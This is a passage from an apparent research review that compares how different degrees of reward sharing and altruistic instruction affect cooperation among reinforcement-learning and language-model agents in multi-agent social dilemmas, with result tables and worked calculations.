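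The threshold depends on what the agents learned beforehand. Agents that had learned the game alone, and had never been selfish in a group, also learned to cooperate with slightly less sharing, though more slowly. The self-interest level estimated in this way therefore measures how much sharing is needed to break selfish habits, and less may be enough if those habits never form.

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested nine games at five levels of exchange, expressed as a ratio equal to α. The table gives the group's average total at each level, and the last column gives the lowest level that reached at least 95 per cent of the best total.

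| Game, and what cooperation means | α = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Least α needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coop Mining: mine gold together, not iron alone | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 | 0.25 |
| Coins: leave the other player's coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 | 0.5 |
| Clean Up: clean the river | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 | 0.5 |
| Mushrooms: eat kinds that reward others | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 | 0.5 |
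| Prisoner's Dilemma: collect cooperative tokens | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 | 0.5 |
| Harvest, rooms with one entrance: let apples regrow | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 | 0.75 |
| Harvest, rooms with two entrances: let apples regrow | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 | 0.75 |
| Harvest, open field: let apples regrow | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 | 1 |
| Gift Refinement: give away tokens, which then gain value | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 | 1 |

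Both studies give 0.5 for Clean Up. For harvesting, one gives 0.4 and the other up to 1, possibly because their maps and training methods differ. The open field also only just misses the cut-off at α = 0.75, where agents earned 94 per cent of the best total. Gift Refinement is a clearer case for full sharing, because agents at α = 0.75 earned only two thirds of what they earned with a common reward.

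Guo and colleagues also trained agents to steer as much of the reward as possible to others. In Clean Up these agents reached 1,411, more than agents with a common reward did. In the open field they reached only 255 because they left apples for one another that nobody then ate, the same mistake made by the driver who gave no weight to its own time.

### Why sharing everything can be harder to learn from

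In Clean Up, agents with a common reward earned little more than half as much as agents at α = 0.5, even though a common reward gives every agent the objective the designer cares about. Guo and colleagues and Willis and colleagues both suggest that the cause is credit assignment, the problem of working out which action led to which reward.

A simple calculation shows how this might happen. Suppose seven agents have rewards that fluctuate independently and by equal amounts, and one tries an action that earns it an extra apple. If it learns from the total reward instead of only its own, the fluctuations of all seven agents make the effect of the apple harder to detect, and it needs seven times as many tries to be equally sure that the action helped. At altruism level α, it needs 1 + 6α² times as many tries as it would with its own reward alone. If the action earns an apple for another agent,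 as cleaning does, the apple counts in the agent's reward only with weight α, and the factor becomes (1 + 6α²)/α².

| Tries needed, compared with a selfish agent learning to feed itself | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To notice an extra apple for itself | 1 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 7 |
| To notice an extra apple for another agent | never | 22 | 10 | 7.8 | 7 |

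Raising α from 0.5 to 1 makes cleaning slightly easier to learn and harvesting nearly three times as hard to learn. A marginal-contribution objective would remove much of this noise, but the designer would need to know what the group would have earned without the agent.

A related problem is the lazy agent, which does little while its teammates work. Under a common reward it receives as much as they do, so training reinforces whatever it was doing when they succeeded. This idling is a failure to learn rather than free-riding in the usual sense, because an agent that maximises the group's total gains nothing by idling when its work would raise that total.

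It can be hard to tell such failures from bad equilibria. In Commons Harvest, seven agents with a common reward collected fewer apples than one agent alone. Willis and colleagues blame the difficulty of coordinating, noting that everyone would have been better off if six agents had stood in a corner while the seventh used what it had learned by itself. But several agents would have to change their behaviour at once to reach that arrangement, so the group might also have been at a poor equilibrium of a common-interest game. To find out, one would have to hold six agents' behaviour fixed and check whether the seventh could raise the total.

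The results are clearer in a third game, Externality Mushrooms. Five agents can eat red mushrooms, which give 1 point to the eater, or green ones, which give 2 points shared among everyone. Eating a colour makes more of it grow. An agent that eats green gets fewer points at first but more in the end, because its neighbours then eat green mushrooms too. Agents that started in a full group settled on red, although each would have gained by switching to the greener behaviour, so they were not at an equilibrium. Agents that had trained in gradually larger groups found the better strategy without sharing rewards, and sharing made them do slightly worse.

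The idea that a team might do better if its members stay partly selfish is several years old. Durugkar, Liebman and Stone studied the balance between individual preferences and a shared objective in 2020. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, treated the lazy agent as a known reason not to train a team on its total reward alone. More recent results show that the advantage of partial selfishness depends on the game. In five of Guo and colleagues' nine games, a common reward gave the highest average total. In the other four, α = 0.5 did, but the difference was large only in Clean Up, where results also varied widely between runs.

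### Who does the cleaning?

In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) had agents add up the logarithms of returns instead of the returns themselves. Each agent maximises the logarithm of its own expected return plus α times the sum of the logarithms of the others' returns. A logarithm rises by the same amount whenever a return doubles, so an extra apple counts for more if it goes to an agent that has few.

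Taking logarithms of payoffs lowers the altruism needed for stable cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player gets 4 if both cooperate, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 1. Under ordinary altruism, the defector gains 1 and the other player loses 3, so cooperation is stable from α = 1/3. With logarithms, the gain is log(5/4) and the loss is log(4), so the threshold drops to log(5/4)/log(4), about 0.16.

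In Clean Up, Xu and colleagues compared the fair objective with the ordinary sum for seven agents at α = 1. With the fair objective, the group ate about 120 apples per game, spread fairly evenly among the agents. With the ordinary sum, it ate about 40, and two agents harvested while the other five cleaned or did nothing.

The agents with the ordinary sum were trying to maximise the total, but they reached only a third of the other group's total. Since a higher total was possible, they were either stuck at a poor equilibrium or had not learned enough. Training lasted only 300,000 steps, so slow learning is plausible. Xu and colleagues suggest that the logarithms shrink the signal from other agents' rewards, so an agent can detect the signal from its own. When they varied α in the fair version, 0.7 gave the most apples and 1 the fewest. A second learning method did best at 0.5, but its results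 were very noisy. They have no proof that either method converges to an equilibrium.

A division of labour can also work well for the group and badly for some of its members. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained five agents in Clean Up, tuning each method on a few trial runs and then testing it on eight new ones. Benevolent agents, whose reward rose with the average reward of the others, ate the most apples as a group (1,530), but the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. Agents that were instead penalised for being ahead of or behind the others ate about 12 per cent fewer apples in total, but each did about a fifth of the cleaning and got about a fifth of the apples.

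Linear altruists would not object to the first arrangement, but the agents did not fully maximise the group's total. When two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 points instead of 1, the total would have been higher if those two had eaten more of the apples, but they ate about as many as the others.

Altruistic objectives depend on other agents' rewards, which agents from different makers may not reveal. Mohamed and colleagues therefore also tested a method in which each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then applies the same prediction to what it sees others do. In Clean Up, this worked about as well as knowing the true rewards. When agents could see only the area around them, it still worked for benevolent agents, but the fairness-minded ones stopped cooperating.

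### Telling a language model to be altruistic

A designer of reinforcement learners can set α exactly. With language models, the designer usually writes an instruction, and its effect depends on how the model interprets it. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, by Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), is the largest of the recent tests. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games, half with a collective attitude and half with a selfish one. The same models then coded the strategies as 9,216 programs, which played in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 for 20 rounds. Willis and colleagues drew 200 random groups for every mixture of the two attitudes.

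The first is a public goods game in which contributions are doubled, as in Ledyard's experiment. In the second, everyone receives a benefit of 2 if at least half the group give up 1 each, and otherwise nobody receives it. In the third, the players harvest a resource that regrows, but if everyone takes the larger amount in even one round, the resource is destroyed.

Welfare fell in all three games as the share of selfish strategies grew. In the public goods game, Gemini's groups did well even when every strategy was selfish, because those strategies often cooperated until the last round, whereas GPT's selfish groups contributed almost nothing. In the shared-resource game, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four, but in groups of 64 even its collective strategies reached only half of the possible welfare.

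In the threshold game, the collective strategies contributed too much. Total welfare is highest when exactly half of the group contributes, since each additional contributor gives up 1 and adds nothing. A full altruist would therefore stop contributing once enough others did. The collective strategies mostly kept contributing, so the instruction had made them generous but had not made them maximise the total. As a result, welfare was highest when only about half of the group had the collective attitude.

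Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each choose a model and an attitude and tend to copy users who earn more. They ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size. The table shows welfare on a scale from 0 per cent, the lowest possible total, to 100 per cent, the highest.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
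|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Threshold | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selfish users exploit collective ones in these experiments. In the public goods game, someone who keeps their money earns exactly 1 more per round than a contributor in the same group, so copying successful users spreads selfishness. Small groups offer some protection. If half of all users are collective, one in sixteen groups of four is all collective and does very well, which gives others a reason to copy its members. A group of 64 would practically never be all collective. The three models are small and ran with little reasoning to save money, so stronger models might write better strategies, but the incentive to copy whoever earns most would remain.

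### A few agents that always give

One can also add a few agents that cooperate unconditionally, instead of changing everyone's instructions. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a public goods game with ten players and ten rounds. Zero, one or two of the players were simple programs that always gave everything. The rest were copies of GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash or DeepSeek-V3. There were 108 sessions, three for each combination of conditions.

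Without the programs, the models started by giving about 55 per cent of their wealth, and contributions then fell by roughly 3 percentage points a round. One unconditional giver stopped the decline, and two made contributions rise slowly. Making each player's contributions public slowed the decline.

The models took some advantage of the givers. Each round they wrote down how much they expected the others to contribute, and they gave less relative to that expectation when the group included givers. GPT-4.1 was an exception when there were two givers and everyone could see who gave what. In a final one-off round with strangers, most agents went back to acting in their own interest, so the givers had changed the group's behaviour without making its members lastingly more altruistic.

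Linear altruism describes these models' behavior poorly. In a single round, each token a player gives returns 0.3 to that player and 2.7 in total to the other nine, so a linear altruist would give everything if α were above 0.26 and nothing if it were below. The models gave intermediate amounts and adjusted them to what others did, much as Ledyard's students did.

### Fish and electricity

Altruistic instructions can also make agents too cautious. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had groups of language models fish from a lake. The agents began with altruistic norms, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", selfish norms, or a mixture. They could punish one another, learn from those who did well and vote on a shared rule. An agent that caught too little starved. Gupta and colleagues tested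 seven models, with ten runs of up to 50 rounds per condition, and counted the rounds until the fish ran out or the first agent starved.

In the poor lake, where fish bred slowly, groups of the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer with altruistic norms. The smaller models overfished and collapsed early whatever norms they started with. In the rich lake, where fish bred quickly, the smaller models often lasted longer with selfish norms, because altruists sometimes caught too little to live on. DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit there, especially when it started with selfish norms, as it kept adjusting its catch. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o settled on cautious rules and lasted about 30 rounds. With ten runs per condition, the differences between models are more reliable than the effect of the starting norms, which was small in the rich lake and not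 significant on average in the poor one.

An altruist in the linear model would not starve to save fish that nobody needed. These agents misjudged the situation by following a rule of restraint that was wrong for a lake with plenty of fish. No equilibrium required them to do so.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that separates poor play from bad equilibria unusually well. Four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) drew electricity from a shared reserve that refilled itself, fastest when it was partly full. Each agent was told only to keep its own supply going, and the agents could not communicate. All three models preserved the reserve when demand did not exceed the fastest rate of refilling. When demand was 20 per cent above that rate, they asked for an average of 21 per cent more than the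 reserve could replace during the first 12 rounds. By rounds 5 to 7 the reserve had fallen below the level at which it refilled fastest, which reduced the agents' own later supply.

Selfish agents could have avoided this collapse by planning well. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that if service in each round counts 5 per cent less than in the round before, purely self-interested planners keep the reserve going, as does a planner who cares about the whole group. The models behaved like players who care much less about the future, and an equally short-sighted altruist might also have caused the collapse.

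The same paper cites an earlier test, GovSim (2024), in which most groups of language models also failed to preserve a renewable resource. Without a benchmark for selfish play, such a result cannot show whether the agents had the wrong goals or planned badly.

Another approach is to give a model a measured degree of concern for others instead of a general attitude. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) does this in the Centipede Game, where two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let the stakes grow. Social value orientation is a psychological measure of how much weight a person gives to others' welfare, so it is close to α. The paper's aim is to make models play more like people, and a two-player game provides little evidence about large groups.

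### Which theoretical effects have the experiments tested?

Experiments have tested poor stable states most directly, though mainly for selfish agents. Guo and colleagues treated agents trained on a common reward as cooperators and agents trained on their own reward as defectors, then measured how each type did in every mixture. In the harvest games and in Coins, Mushrooms and Gift Refinement, an agent does better by defecting if some others defect, but by cooperating if everyone else cooperates. If these are the only two ways to behave, universal cooperation and universal defection are both stable for selfish agents. In the open field, selfish learners ended up with 67 apples, although there was a stable outcome worth several times as much, so the price of anarchy there is far above the price of stability.

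None of these experiments shows altruism creating a bad equilibrium, as it did for Ann and Ben. But one of Mohamed and colleagues' games has a bad equilibrium that even altruists can get stuck in, and their agents got out of it. In Escape Room, a door opens only if three of five agents pull a lever at the same moment. An agent loses 1 each time it pulls, and each agent at the open door gains 10. The best total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17, with three agents pulling and two at the door. If nobody else is pulling, an agent that pulls loses 1 and helps no one, so doing nothing is an equilibrium at every α, as not pushing the button was for Regan's utilitarians.

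Selfish learners stayed in the poor equilibrium and earned nothing, while benevolent learners earned 17. This is probably because learning agents try actions at random, so three of them sometimes pull the lever at the same time, and only agents that value the others' gains then learn to repeat it. The result supports the view that trial and error can move altruists out of a poor equilibrium, at least in a small group where such coincidences are reasonably common. However, the same agents took the loss from pulling the lever every time. When Mohamed and colleagues gave the agents a record of past earnings to spread this loss, the total fell to about a quarter of the best possible, because the agents had no way to tell whose turn it was.

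There is less evidence on whether mixed populations cause harm. Willis and colleagues' reinforcement learners showed no such harm in Commons Harvest, where each cooperator added to the group raised the total reward. But these agents had finished learning before they were compared. The harm in Brown's three-road example depends on selfish drivers changing their routes in response to altruists, and agents that no longer learn can respond only in ways they have already learned.

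The threshold game gives a small example of the harm. If 31 of 64 players contribute, they miss the threshold by one, and the group's total is 33 instead of the 64 it would have if nobody contributed. On the welfare scale in the table, a consistently selfish group, in which nobody ever contributes, would score 24 per cent. After 2,000 generations of users copying one another, the average was slightly lower, at 23 per cent, evidently because the remaining contributions were too few to reach the threshold most of the time.

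None of these experiments tested whether a mixture of altruists and selfish agents can cycle forever, as Mia, Noah, Olga and Pete did. Researchers have looked at stability among agents that are all selfish. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) studies cycles among simple reinforcement learners on a road network with Braess's paradox, and *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) puts 18 language-model agents on similar networks and varies how it presents past rounds to them.

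A game like Mia's might be especially difficult for language models because its only equilibria require players to randomise. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) reports that language-model agents working from prompts alone have trouble randomising reliably. A direct test would need only four agents and two machines, with one agent instructed to minimise the total time and each of the other three to minimise its own time.
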